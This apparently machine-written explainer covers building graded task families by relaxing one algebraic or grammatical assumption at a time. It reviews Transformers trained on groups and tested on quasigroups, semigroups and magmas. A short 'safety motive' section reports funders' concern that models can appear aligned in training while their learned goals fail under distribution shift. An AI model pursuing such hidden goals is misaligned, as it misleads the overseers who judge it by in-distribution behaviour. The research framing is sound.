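# Relaxing structural assumptions one at a time to test out-of-distribution generalization

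## What does it mean to relax one assumption at a time, and what can it show?

Relaxing structural assumptions one at a time is a method for finding out what a trained machine-learning model has learned. A structural assumption is a rule that every instance of a task obeys, such as the rule in some arithmetic tasks that the order of the two numbers makes no difference. Relaxing an assumption means removing or weakening it. The experimenter starts with a task whose rules are known, relaxes one, keeps the others as far as logic allows, and measures the model's accuracy again. Repeating this step produces a graded family, a set of tasks ordered by which assumptions they still satisfy. The point in the family where accuracy drops is a clue to which rules the model relied on.

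### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

Developers normally test a model on new examples from the same source as its training data, which is called an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs or tasks that had zero or near-zero probability under the training distribution. OOD generalization is how well the model performs on these inputs or tasks.

A good in-distribution score doesn't show which strategy a model uses. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain why for language models. The usual score is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true distribution p with the model's distribution q by summing p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)) over all strings x. A string with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the sum, so the model can do anything with it without affecting the score. To demonstrate this, they trained three versions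 of a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, on one artificial language. One version had only ordinary training, while the other two also saw examples of either good or bad ways to continue strings that break the language's rules. All three reached the same minimal test loss but handled the rule-breaking strings very differently.

So to identify the strategy, a researcher has to test outside the training distribution, usually with a benchmark of realistic shifts. The best-known collection, WILDS, covers medical images, satellite images and text. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a common way to sort such shifts. In a diversity shift, the test inputs come from a region that the training data didn't cover, while the process generating the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, an accidental link in the training data, say between cows and green fields, weakens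 or reverses.

In real data, several things usually change at once. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) notes that in benchmarks built from real networks of linked items, altered features, altered links, biased labels, missing values and sampling quirks often occur together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Similarly, a model might read scans well at one hospital and badly at another, where the scanner, the patients and the doctors who labelled the scans are all different. Nobody can tell from the accuracy score alone which of these differences caused the drop.

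Some researchers create the shift themselves. *ControlledShifts* (2026), on predicting the paths of road users, divides an existing set of recordings into seen and unseen parts along a chosen characteristic, so that format and quality stay fixed and only that characteristic varies. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) used simulated driving. They described each environment by five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users) and tested driving models in conditions that differed from training on exactly one, two or three of them. Moving from countryside to city, or from day to night, reduced performance by about 31% each, while moderate rain reduced it by only about 7%. An average over all conditions would have hidden that difference. The effects were also not additive. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while changes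 of season and time of day were especially harmful together. Varying one factor at a time, or relaxing one assumption at a time, can miss such interactions.

### What a fall in accuracy implies

Relaxing a structural assumption usually changes the right answers, because it changes the rule that produces them. This differs from a shift such as nightfall, which does not change the right way to steer round a bend. If a model does well while an assumption holds and badly when only that assumption is relaxed, its learned strategy probably depended on the assumption.

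If accuracy drops when an assumption is relaxed, the model probably relied on that assumption, but there are other possible explanations. The relaxed task may be impossible to solve from the information given, in which case every solver would fail. Experimenters therefore have to compare the model's accuracy with the accuracy ceiling, which is the best any solver could reach, rather than with 100%. Removing the assumption may also have changed something else, such as the length of the inputs or a second rule. A steady score doesn't prove that the model ignored the assumption either, since it may have had another method to fall back on.

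A network trained only on addition has no way to infer from a symbol alone that it now stands for subtraction. The experimenter has to either supply examples in the input from which the model can infer the new operation, or train a new model on each member of the family. The first method tests whether an existing strategy carries over, while the second tests how easily a network can learn each set of rules, so a result from one is poor evidence about the other.

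### Addition and subtraction modulo 5

Algebra suits the method because its rules are exact and a computer can check them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, define an algebra as one or more sets, operations on those sets, and equations, called axioms, that the operations must satisfy. The structures that matter here have one set and one operation, written ∘, that combines two elements into a third. Abe, Maehara and Sato (2021), in *Abelian Neural Networks*, list four properties that such an operation may have:

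- Associativity: (x ∘ y) ∘ z = x ∘ (y ∘ z) for all elements.
- Identity: some element e leaves every x unchanged from either side, so that x ∘ e = e ∘ x = x.
- Inverses: every x has a partner that combines with it, in either order, to give e.
- Commutativity: x ∘ y = y ∘ x for all elements.

A group's operation is associative and has an identity and inverses. An abelian group's operation is also commutative, while a semigroup's need only be associative. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) adds quasigroups and magmas. In a quasigroup, the equations a ∘ x = b and y ∘ a = b always have exactly one solution each (unique division), but the operation need not be associative. A magma is any set with a two-input operation, which need not satisfy any axioms.

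The numbers 0 to 4 are enough to see the differences. To calculate modulo 5, divide the ordinary result by 5 and keep the remainder, so 3 + 4 = 2. For a negative result, add 5, so 1 − 3 = 3.

| Property | Addition modulo 5 | Subtraction modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Associativity | Holds: (3 + 4) + 2 = 4 and 3 + (4 + 2) = 4 | Fails: (1 − 2) − 3 = 1, but 1 − (2 − 3) = 2 |
| Two-sided identity | Holds: 0 + 3 = 3 and 3 + 0 = 3 | Fails: 3 − 0 = 3, but 0 − 3 = 2 |
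| Inverses | Hold: 1 + 4 = 0, 2 + 3 = 0 and 0 + 0 = 0 | Undefined, since there is no two-sided identity |
| Commutativity | Holds: 3 + 4 = 2 and 4 + 3 = 2 | Fails: 3 − 1 = 2, but 1 − 3 = 3 |
| Unique division | Holds: 3 + x = 4 only when x = 1 | Holds: 3 − x = 4 only when x = 4, and y − 3 = 4 only when y = 2 |

One counterexample is enough to show that a property fails. No number, including 0, can be the identity for subtraction, because e − x = x requires e to equal 2x, which is 2 when x is 1 and 4 when x is 2. Unique division still holds for every pair of numbers a and b, because the only solution to a − x = b is x = a − b, and the only solution to y − a = b is y = a + b.

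Addition modulo 5 is therefore an abelian group, and subtraction modulo 5 is a quasigroup. Moving from addition to subtraction drops associativity, commutativity and the two-sided identity at once, along with inverses, which depend on the identity. If a model trained on addition failed on subtraction, any of these losses might be the cause. A cleaner step is to replace addition with "take the larger of the two numbers", which Abe and colleagues give as an example of a semigroup operation. On the numbers 0 to 4, this operation is still associative and commutative, and 0 is still an identity. It lacks inverses and unique division, because no number combines with 3 to give 0.

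Todd and colleagues consider two strategies that show how such a family could be used to tell models apart. They train small Transformers on lists of facts of the form "ab = c". The letters stand for different elements in each list, so the model must work out the operation from the facts. One possible shortcut, commutative copying, answers "ba" by finding "ab" and repeating its result. Under subtraction modulo 5, this gives the wrong answer for the 20 of 25 ordered pairs in which the two numbers differ. Another strategy, cancellation, rules out results already used by facts that share an element with the question, and it still works for subtraction. Given 3 − 0 = 3, 3 − 1 = 2, 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 3 = 0, it correctly leaves 4 as the answer to 3 − 4. A model that copies and a model that cancels could therefore score equally well on suitable questions about addition but score differently on subtraction.

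For magmas, even the best solver's expected accuracy has a ceiling. If someone fills in a five-by-five table at random, knowing 24 of its entries doesn't help predict the last one. No solver can expect to get that entry right more than one time in five, so a drop to 20% is not evidence of a weakness in the model.

### Rules of languages and of games

A formal language is a set of strings that obey exact rules. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) treats such a language as the strings that satisfy two rules at once. The language aⁿbⁿ (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on) requires equal numbers of a's and b's, and requires all a's to come before all b's. The prompt "bbaab" has already broken the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in training on this language, but one more a would still make the counts equal. A model that adds that a shows rule extrapolation,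 because it follows one rule even though the other is already broken. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by how powerful a machine is needed to recognize them, from regular through context-free and context-sensitive to recursively enumerable. Requiring an even number of a's gives a regular language, aⁿbⁿ is context-free, and aⁿbⁿcⁿ is context-sensitive. Mészáros and colleagues caution that this ranking may be unrelated to how hard a language is for a neural network, and that the same language can be split into rules in more than one way.

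Games offer a third kind of family, because a designer can change one rule without changing the board or pieces. One chess variant changes where play begins by shuffling the pieces on the back rank, and another changes which moves are legal by forbidding castling. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly sorts shifts by the component that changed, such as the starting state or what the player can observe in a given state. It also advises researchers to claim robustness only for the conditions they tested, so researchers who tested a program only on shuffled pieces could not claim that it copes with new legal moves.

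### Distance between rules and distance between data

A structured distance measures how far apart two tasks in a family are by how much their rules differ. For associativity, one can count the triples of elements that violate it. Addition modulo 5 violates it for none of the 125 triples, while subtraction violates it for 100, because (a − b) − c and a − (b − c) differ by 2c and agree only when c is 0. Mallak and Maalouf use a simpler structured distance, the number of environmental factors that changed. Their results show its weakness, since rain and nightfall each count as one change but harm performance by very different amounts.

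A statistical shift measure depends only on the two sets of data, not on the rules behind them. If each task presents all 25 pairs of numbers equally often, the questions are identical for addition and subtraction, and each answer from 0 to 4 appears five times in both. A measure based on questions alone, or on answers alone, therefore shows no difference. A measure based on questions together with their answers does show one, because 20 of the 25 answers differ. Swapping the names of 0 and 1 in addition gives the same group under other labels, and every axiom still holds, yet 21 of the 25 entries differ from the original table, so by that count the relabelled group is further from addition than subtraction is.

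Which distance better predicts failure presumably depends on what the model has learned. New labels should hurt a network that has memorized the table, but not one that infers the operation from the examples it receives, as Todd and colleagues' training requires. Few experiments test this directly. Statistical predictors have a mixed record on ordinary benchmarks. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting OOD accuracy, some based on the discrepancy between distributions, across 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on artificially corrupted data but did not work well on complex natural shifts.

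### The safety motive

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of AI safety research, opens its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, by asking why models that behave well in training fail elsewhere and whether those failures can be predicted. It says current systems can appear aligned in distribution, behaving as their developers intend, while the goals they have actually learned fail under distribution shift. It attributes this partly to underspecification, where many solutions fit the training objective equally well and training may settle on one that breaks down when conditions change. Under the heading "Forecasting failures ex ante", the funder asks which observable signals best predict later misbehaviour. It also asks for simplified, controlled settings in which misaligned behaviour reliably appears. The accompanying funding call, which closed in May 2026, offered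 up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises similar questions. Its international fund began in 2025 and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. One of the fund's research agendas, UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, starts from the point that infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere. In it, UK AISI asks when networks that appear aligned in training stop generalizing that alignment to new situations. It describes most current explanations of OOD failures as "post-hoc stories" rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. It also seeks the simplest toy settings in which such a failure is the most probable outcome.

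Neither agenda proposes relaxing axioms or rules one at a time. The method fits their requests for controlled settings and advance prediction, but a wrong product in a small algebra is far removed from a harmful act by a deployed system. A model that miscalculates 3 − 4 has made an error, but it is not necessarily pursuing the wrong goal. Schmidt Sciences asks what would distinguish unintended goals from "error, confusion, or brittle generalization", and its call lists benchmarks without a credible argument for their validity as a common reason proposals fail.

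## How can a family of tasks be built so that only one assumption changes?

To build a graded family, an experimenter lists the assumptions behind the original task, works out which combinations of them can exist, and draws many tasks from each combination. The tasks should match in everything else, including size, vocabulary and how often each answer occurs. The experimenter does all this before testing the model. Much of the difficulty arises because some assumptions imply others.

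### Which combinations of axioms can exist

Associativity, a two-sided identity and unique division can each be present or absent, but only seven of the eight combinations exist. A loop is a quasigroup with an identity, and a monoid is a semigroup with an identity. Each example below has exactly the properties marked "yes", but the names don't exclude the other properties. For instance, every group is also a loop.

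| Structure | Associativity | Identity | Unique division | Example on the numbers 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Addition modulo 5 |
| Loop | No | Yes | Yes | The five-element table further down |
| Monoid | Yes | Yes | No | The larger of the two numbers |
| Quasigroup | No | No | Yes | Subtraction modulo 5 |
| Semigroup | Yes | No | No | Always the first number |
| Magma with an identity | No | Yes | No | The difference, ignoring its sign |
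| Magma | No | No | No | Multiply, add 1, reduce modulo 5 |
| None | Yes | No | Yes | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because a group's identity cannot be removed while keeping associativity and unique division. Suppose an operation on a non-empty set has both properties. Let a be any element, and let e be the solution to e ∘ a = a. Any element b equals a ∘ x for some x, so e ∘ b = e ∘ (a ∘ x) = (e ∘ a) ∘ x = a ∘ x = b, and e is a left identity. The mirror-image argument gives a right identity f, and e = e ∘ f = f, so e is an identity on both sides. Unique division also gives every element an inverse, so the structure is a group.

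The structures form a lattice shaped like a cube with one corner missing. Magmas are at the bottom, groups are at the top, and each edge upward adds one property. One route adds associativity, then an identity, then unique division, passing through semigroups and monoids. Another adds unique division, then an identity, then associativity, passing through quasigroups and loops. Only two edges lead down from groups. Removing unique division gives a monoid, and removing associativity gives a loop.

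Relaxing a group to a monoid also matters outside pure algebra. Zhang and colleagues point out that sizes, counts and prices form only a monoid under addition. Modelling size as a cyclic group would imply that enlarging the largest object produces the smallest one.

The properties that survive a relaxation also depend on how the experimenter lists the assumptions. The usual definition of a group lists inverses rather than unique division. Dropping associativity then allows the unsigned difference as an operation, where 0 is the identity and every number is its own inverse. But 2 ∘ x = 1 has two solutions, 1 and 3, and 2 ∘ x = 4 has none, so a model that relies on cancellation would fail too. Listing unique division instead avoids this problem, because dropping associativity then leaves a loop.

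Small loops are no use for this purpose. All loops with up to four elements are groups, as *Non-Associative Loops for Holger Bech Nielsen* notes. With five elements there are six loops, not counting relabelled copies, and one of them is a group. This is one of the other five:

| ∘ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
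| **3** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Here (1 ∘ 1) ∘ 2 = 0 ∘ 2 = 2, but 1 ∘ (1 ∘ 2) = 1 ∘ 3 = 4. Associativity fails for 51 of the loop's 125 triples, the most possible for a five-element loop, compared with 100 for subtraction. The 61 triples that contain the identity always obey associativity, so keeping the identity limits how far an experimenter can relax associativity.

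This loop isn't commutative either, since 2 ∘ 3 = 0 and 3 ∘ 2 = 1. Every commutative five-element loop is a group, so a five-element loop that isn't associative can't be commutative. With six elements, either property can fail while the other holds. In one commutative six-element loop, every element combined with itself gives the identity. This is impossible in a six-element group, so the loop isn't associative. The rotations and reflections of a triangle form a non-commutative group of six elements, the smallest possible size. Seven elements would be a poor choice because the only seven-element group is commutative.

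### Drawing tasks at random

A five-element table has 25 entries with five options each, which makes about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible tables. Filling in each entry at random produces a random magma. But only 161,280 of these tables are quasigroups and 183,732 are semigroups (Balzin and Shminke, 2021, *A Neural Network for Semigroups*), so drawing random tables and keeping those that satisfy an axiom would almost never work.

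The table of a finite quasigroup is a Latin square, in which every element appears exactly once in each row and each column. One way to make a Latin square is to add a row at a time, choosing at random among the rows that fit. This always produces a complete square, by a theorem cited in *Random sampling of Latin squares via binary contingency tables and probabilistic divide-and-conquer* (2017), but it favours some squares over others. With four elements, every Latin square is a rearrangement of the table of one of two groups. A quarter of the squares come from the group in which every element is its own inverse, but the row-by-row method produces them only a sixth of the time.

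The widely used alternative is a 1996 method by Jacobson and Matthews, according to *Random Latin squares and Sudoku designs generation* (Fontana, 2013). It represents an n × n square as an n × n × n cube of zeros and ones, in which the 1s mark which symbol is at each row and column. Every line of cells parallel to an edge of the cube therefore sums to 1. Each step adds 1 to some cells and subtracts 1 from others without changing those sums. This sometimes leaves a −1 in a cell, and *On uniformly generating Latin squares* (2010) describes how the method passes through such "improper" squares to reach proper ones. In the long run every Latin square is equally likely, but *Exact sampling algorithms for Latin squares and Sudoku matrices via probabilistic divide-and-conquer* (2015) notes that there is no proof that the method approaches this uniform distribution quickly.

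If the experimenter starts from a group's table and stops the run too early, the resulting quasigroups will still resemble the group, and a model may appear to cope without associativity even though it rarely had to. One simple check is to compare the share of associative triples after short and long runs. Todd and colleagues based their quasigroup generator on the Jacobson–Matthews method, but they describe their generators for semigroups and magmas only as custom code.

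Even when quasigroups are sampled uniformly, they nearly always lack both associativity and an identity, so a model's failure on them can't be attributed to either loss alone. Only one in 576 five-element Latin squares has a two-sided identity, and among eight-element squares only about one in 25 million does.

Loops separate the two. Rearranging the rows and columns of any Latin square until one row and one column match their headings produces a loop. Conversely, swapping the columns under the headings 1 and 2 in the five-element loop above removes the two-sided identity but keeps unique division, and the operation stays non-associative. Rearrangement can also restore an axiom by accident, so the experimenter has to recheck every axiom afterwards. For example, reordering the columns of the subtraction table can turn it into the addition table.

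Software can help build these task families. *Computing with small quasigroups and loops* describes LOOPS, a package for the algebra program GAP that builds quasigroups and loops from tables or from groups. LOOPS doesn't classify a quasigroup with an identity as a loop unless the user declares it to be one, so the axioms still need to be checked separately from its type labels.

For semigroups, Balzin and Shminke used smallsemi, a catalogue of semigroups with up to eight elements. It groups together tables that differ only in their labels or in the order of the two inputs. There are 1,160 such classes with five elements, 836,021 with seven and about 1.8 billion with eight. Drawing random classes instead of random tables makes operations with few tables come up more often. For example, with five elements, an operation that always returns the same element has only five tables, one for each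 possible result, so it comes up about 32 times as often when drawing classes.

Splitting the data by class also keeps training and test data apart. Balzin and Shminke put 10% of the classes in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 80% in the test set before generating the relabelled tables. If they had split the tables directly, the test set could have contained training semigroups under other labels.

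### Matching everything else

Changing an axiom often changes how common each answer is. In a five-element quasigroup, every answer appears five times among the 25 products. If the product is instead the larger of two numbers from 0 to 4, 4 appears nine times and 0 appears once. One semigroup in Balzin and Shminke's paper has the same answer for 20 of its 25 products, so always giving that answer would score 80% without using associativity.

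To deal with unbalanced answers, one can either choose questions so that each answer is correct equally often, or report the score from always giving the most common answer. Forcing a random magma to contain each answer exactly five times is a mistake because it adds a rule, and anyone who knew that rule could work out the last entry by counting the other 24.

The tasks should also have the same number of elements and examples. Todd and colleagues found that their model needed more facts in the prompt for larger groups. On questions solvable by cancellation, its accuracy was 57% after five facts, 97% after 50 and 76% after 200. Comparing groups with 50 facts to quasigroups with 200 would therefore confuse the effect of the axioms with that of prompt length.

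### Three protocols

An experimenter can run a finished family in three ways, which answer different questions.

One protocol is to test a fixed model on the relaxed task without any information about the change. In algebra this reveals little, because the score only measures how many entries the old and new operation tables share. A model that keeps adding modulo 5 would score 20% if the right answers now came from subtraction, and 36% if they came from taking the larger number. The protocol makes more sense when the input itself shows that a rule no longer holds, as "bbaab" does for a model trained on aⁿbⁿ.

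Another way is to put examples of the relaxed task in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, and test whether its strategy carries over. Todd and colleagues did this by training a model on sequences of 200 facts about groups with 3 to 10 elements, then presenting facts from other structures. In sequences this long, about 90% of the questions repeated an earlier fact, so they also tested the model on sequences with no other copy of the question "xy" or its reverse "yx". The choice of facts also matters, because it generally takes four products to show that associativity fails, such as 1 ∘ 1, 0 ∘ 2, 1 ∘ 2 and 1 ∘ 3 in the loop above. A prompt without such a set gives the model no direct evidence that the axiom no longer holds.

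The remaining option is to train a new model on the relaxed task, which tests whether that kind of network can learn the rules at all. Balzin and Shminke trained a network to complete five-element semigroup tables with half of the entries erased.

### Accuracy ceilings

As in the earlier five-element example, no solver can average better than 1/n on the unseen products of a random magma with n elements. If a share s of the test questions repeat earlier facts, the ceiling for the whole test rises to s + (1 − s)/n. With eight elements, the ceiling is 12.5% without repeats and 91.25% with 90% repeats. A solver may therefore score high on magmas just by copying earlier facts.

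Quasigroups are different, because a solver can use elimination. Suppose the following table is a quasigroup on the elements a, b, c and d, with seven products missing:

| ∘ | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | b | c | d | a |
| **b** | a | ? | ? | b |
| **c** | ? | b | ? | ? |
| **d** | ? | a | b | ? |

The row for b ∘ c already contains a and b, and its column already contains d and b, so b ∘ c must be c. Similarly, b ∘ b must be d. For c ∘ c, the row and column initially leave both a and c possible. But b ∘ c = c now puts a c in the same column, so c ∘ c = a.

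Each of the other four entries could be c or d, and there are two consistent ways to fill them in. If both are equally likely, the best solver gets three of the seven missing products right for certain and half of the other four on average, so its expected accuracy is 5/7, or about 71%. If the same nine facts came from a random magma, the best expected accuracy would be 25%.

Todd and colleagues dealt with this by separately testing quasigroup questions for which cancellation leaves only one answer. Their model did far better on those than on quasigroup questions overall. Their version of cancellation would solve b ∘ c and b ∘ b here but not c ∘ c, which takes two steps, so the share of questions it solves is a lower bound on the share that have a definite answer.

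For semigroups, finding the ceiling means counting the ways to complete a table that make it associative. Balzin and Shminke give an example with nine blanks. Filling those blanks with any mixture of 1s and 2s gives an associative table, because every product of three elements then equals 1. There are therefore at least 512 associative completions. If they are all equally likely, no solver can recover the original more than once in 512 attempts on average.

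This is why Balzin and Shminke preferred to measure how often the network's completed table was associative, rather than how often it matched the original. Their better network produced an associative table in 82% of cases but recovered the original in only 15%. They didn't calculate the best possible recovery rate, so we can't tell how close 15% is to it.

### Controls

Four controls help to separate the effect of a missing axiom from these other causes:

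- Report the accuracy ceiling beside every score. For prompts, also report how many questions the model could answer by copying.
- Require high accuracy on the original task first. In Todd and colleagues' experiments, a model with an internal width of 256 reached only 61% on new questions about groups, compared with 99% for a width of 1,024. If the narrower model failed on quasigroups, the missing axiom might have nothing to do with it.
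- Include a model trained on the relaxed task. If it also falls well short of the ceiling, the task may simply be hard for that kind of network, and the original model's failure is weak evidence that it relied on the missing axiom.
- Draw many tasks at each level and train several models. Balzin and Shminke's rate of associative tables ranged from 79% to 85% depending on which semigroups they used for training. Two of Todd and colleagues' models, one with four layers and one with eight, both scored 99.4% on new questions about groups. On questions designed to be solvable through associativity, the four-layer model scored 86% and the eight-layer model 52%.

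## What carries over when the axioms of a group are dropped?

The most direct evidence comes from Transformers that Todd and colleagues trained on groups and tested on weaker structures. One learned strategy, cancellation, clearly carried over to quasigroups, where it is still valid. Overall accuracy on quasigroups was much lower, and on magmas it was close to zero. The model did surprisingly well on semigroups, even though it was poor at using associativity, the only axiom a semigroup must satisfy.

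### Letters without fixed meanings

The training data came from 11 groups. Eight were the cyclic groups C3 to C10, where Cn is addition modulo n. The other three were the dihedral groups D3, D4 and D5, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. They have six, eight and ten elements, and none is commutative.

Each training sequence contained 200 facts written in an alphabet of 16 letters. For each sequence, the program picked one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and randomly assigned each element its own letter. If g, k and m stand for 0, 1 and 2 in addition modulo 3, then "kk = m" and "mk = g" are true. In the next sequence, k might stand for a reflection of a square, so memorizing a meaning for k is useless.

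In earlier experiments where each symbol had a fixed meaning, small Transformers learned to represent numbers with periodic functions, like positions on a clock face. When symbols had no fixed meaning, Todd and colleagues found that networks instead learned strategies that compare one fact with another.

Todd and colleagues' main model had four layers, a width of 1,024 and eight attention heads per layer. An attention head gives different weights to earlier symbols and passes on information from those it weights most. They also trained models on sequences that mixed groups more or less often. More mixing led to a higher training loss but better accuracy on held-out questions, where neither "xy" nor "yx" appears elsewhere in the sequence. A likely reason is that copying solves fewer questions when the same number of facts covers more groups.

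### Five strategies and their tests

Todd and colleagues built sequences containing the facts that each of five possible strategies would need. The examples below use addition modulo 5, with numbers in place of the changing letters. The last two columns show the main model's accuracy after 50 and 200 facts.

| Strategy | Question | Facts that allow an answer | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
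| Verbatim copying | 3 + 4 | 3 + 4 = 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 3 + 4 | 4 + 3 = 2 | 98% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | 3 + 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 99% | 98% |
| Cancellation | 3 + 4 | 3 + 0 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 2 = 0, 3 + 3 = 1 | 97% | 76% |
| Associative composition | 3 + 4 | 2 + 2 = 4, 3 + 2 = 0, 0 + 2 = 2 | 60% | 40% |

Associative composition takes the most steps. Since 4 is 2 + 2, the question becomes 3 + (2 + 2). This equals (3 + 2) + 2, or 0 + 2, and the last fact gives the answer. The 60% score is well below the others, but the four-layer model in the comparison of network sizes scored 86%, so the skill seems to vary between training runs or test conditions.

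The model can score highly on the sequences for one strategy without using that strategy, because those sequences may contain facts that allow another. Todd and colleagues therefore wrote a program for each strategy and ran the programs in turn on 2,000 held-out sequences, giving each program only the questions that the earlier ones had failed to solve. Averaged over prompts of different lengths, identity recognition solved 28.7% of the questions, cancellation a further 39.1% and associativity a further 16.9%. Together they solved 84.7%, compared with 87.3% for the model.

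Without associativity, the programs reach only 67.8%. The model answered about 20% of the questions correctly in some other way. Lucky guesses among a few remaining candidates may account for some of these answers, but the model probably uses associativity some of the time.

### Checking the strategies inside the network

To find out which components do the copying, Todd and colleagues ran the model on one sequence where copying was possible and another where it wasn't. They then replaced a single head's output in the second run with its output from the first. Replacing the output of one head in the final layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head was the main one responsible for commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48.

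This head copies even when copying gives the wrong answer. On dihedral groups, when the prompt contained "yx" but not "xy", the symbol the head promoted most was correct only 32.5% of the time. In D5, for example, only 40 of the 100 ordered pairs give the same result in both orders. The model as a whole scored far higher on commutative copying, so other components must often override the head.

In identity recognition, one head promotes both letters in the question as possible answers, and the copying head suppresses whichever letter earlier facts show to be the identity. If the question is "xe" and e is the identity, only x remains. Todd and colleagues tested this on 5,000 sequences whose questions did not involve the identity. When they shifted the network's internal activity in the direction associated with identity questions, it answered with one of the question's two letters 99.2% of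 the time. To control which letter it chose, they added false facts. Making the left-hand letter look like the identity led the network to answer with the right-hand letter in 96.1% of cases, and the reverse worked in 79.6%.

Cancellation also has two parts. The model tracks which letters belong to the same group, and it lowers the probability of those that earlier facts eliminate. Todd and colleagues looked for a part of the final attention layer's output that encodes the list of group members. They transplanted that part from one sequence into another, which should make the model combine the first sequence's members with the second's eliminations. The model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. A similar transplant of the eliminations worked almost perfectly without identity questions, but only about 75% of the time with them. The model therefore seems to handle identity questions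 through a separate mechanism.

The strategies appeared in much the same order across training runs. The model first learned which letters belong together, then verbatim copying, then commutative copying. It next improved at identity recognition and cancellation together, perhaps because both involve suppressing a wrong answer, and it learned associativity last.

### Results on unfamiliar structures

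| Structure | Properties it must have | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three unseen groups with eight elements | Associativity, identity, unique division | Near-perfect |
| Semigroup | Associativity | Good, apparently near-perfect with enough facts |
| Quasigroup | Unique division | At most about 50%, after 200 facts |
| Magma | None | Near zero |

There are five groups with eight elements, not counting relabelled copies. Training included two of them, C8 and D4, and the test used the other three. One of these, the quaternion group, is not commutative, but the test still relaxes no axiom because groups need not be commutative. The result shows that the model had learned something more general than the tables of 11 particular groups.

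The other three tests each drop more than one property. The model did much better on semigroups than on quasigroups, even though both drop two of the three properties.

Scores on held-out questions also don't show how often commutative copying causes errors when an operation isn't commutative, because those questions exclude "yx" and so the model can't answer them by copying.

### Why quasigroups are only half solved

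Accuracy reached about 100% after around 50 facts on quasigroup questions where cancellation leaves a single answer. Todd and colleagues conclude that cancellation is a general symbolic mechanism that works on any structure with the right property. The accuracy result is good evidence for transfer, because a strategy tied to particular group tables would have failed.

The model's other ways of answering held-out questions become unreliable, because a typical quasigroup has no identity and is not associative. There are also far more quasigroup tables than group tables. *Open Problem* (2026), on how networks complete partly filled operation tables, points out that group tables are Latin squares too. But of the about 1.1 × 10²⁰ eight-element Latin squares, only 22,080 are group tables. A few facts can therefore reveal much more about an unknown group than about an unknown quasigroup. Chernev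 (2026), in *On the Smallest Cayley Table Fill That Uniquely Determines a Group*, investigates how few entries are needed to identify a group, treating relabelled copies as the same group.

However, the ceiling rises quickly as the number of facts grows. Suppose the quasigroup has eight elements and every fact in the prompt is about it. Each of the seven wrong answers to a question appears once in the same row of the table as the correct answer and once in the same column. Cancellation eliminates a wrong answer if the prompt contains either of those two products. If facts are drawn at random, 50 facts eliminate all seven wrong answers for about a fifth of questions, 100 facts for about three-quarters, and 200 facts for about 99%.

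After 50 facts, then, a model could be excellent at cancellation and still have a low overall score. After 200 facts, it should be able to answer almost everything. If these assumptions about the test are right, the model's score of about 50% means it got many solvable questions wrong. This argument would be weaker for a larger quasigroup, because 200 facts would cover less of its table, and Todd and colleagues don't give the size. The model's accuracy on cancellation questions about groups also fell between 50 and 200 facts, so longer prompts seem to reduce accuracy even when the axioms stay the same.

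Another possible cause is false identities. In a group, a fact of the form "zy = z" proves that y is the identity, but in a quasigroup y may leave z unchanged and change every other element. On average, a random eight-element quasigroup contains about four facts that make one of the question's two elements look like an identity. When Todd and colleagues inserted false identity facts into group sequences, the model often wrongly answered with one of the question's own letters. Something similar might happen in quasigroups without any inserted facts. The near-perfect score on cancellation questions after 50 facts counts against this explanation, since many of those prompts should already contain false identities. The explanation could still be right if the problem gets worse as these facts accumulate.

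### The semigroup puzzle

A finite semigroup that isn't a group lacks unique division, so some row or column of its table must repeat an entry. Cancellation, one of the model's best strategies, can therefore eliminate the right answer.

One example is the operation that returns the larger of two numbers from 0 to 4. Suppose the prompt contains every product except 2 ∘ 3 and 3 ∘ 2. The row for 2 contains 2 and 4, and the column for 3 contains 3 and 4. Cancellation rules out these values for 2 ∘ 3 and leaves only 0 and 1, but the answer is 3. Associative composition doesn't help either, because 2 and 3 can each be written only as products that include themselves, so every attempt leads back to 2 ∘ 3.

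It is hard to tell why the model did so well, because the paper doesn't give the semigroup's size, how it was chosen or how often its answers repeat. The paper's descriptions of the result also differ. The main text calls accuracy on held-out semigroup questions good, a caption calls it "non-trivial", and the appendix describes performance on the semigroup as near-perfect with enough facts.

Repeated answers might have made the questions easy. In the most extreme case, every product is the same element, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%. Most eight-element semigroups are less repetitive than this, but in about 96% of their tables, only three elements appear as answers. Every product involving one of those three is the same element, z. The remaining 25 products, which combine the other five elements, can be any of the three answers without breaking associativity.

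If one of those 25 products is missing, the rest of the table doesn't help determine which of the three values it is. The best strategy is then to always answer z, which has an expected score of about 74%. So if the near-perfect score refers to held-out questions about an eight-element semigroup, that semigroup was probably more regular than most. A model that applied cancellation strictly would reject z because it had appeared so often.

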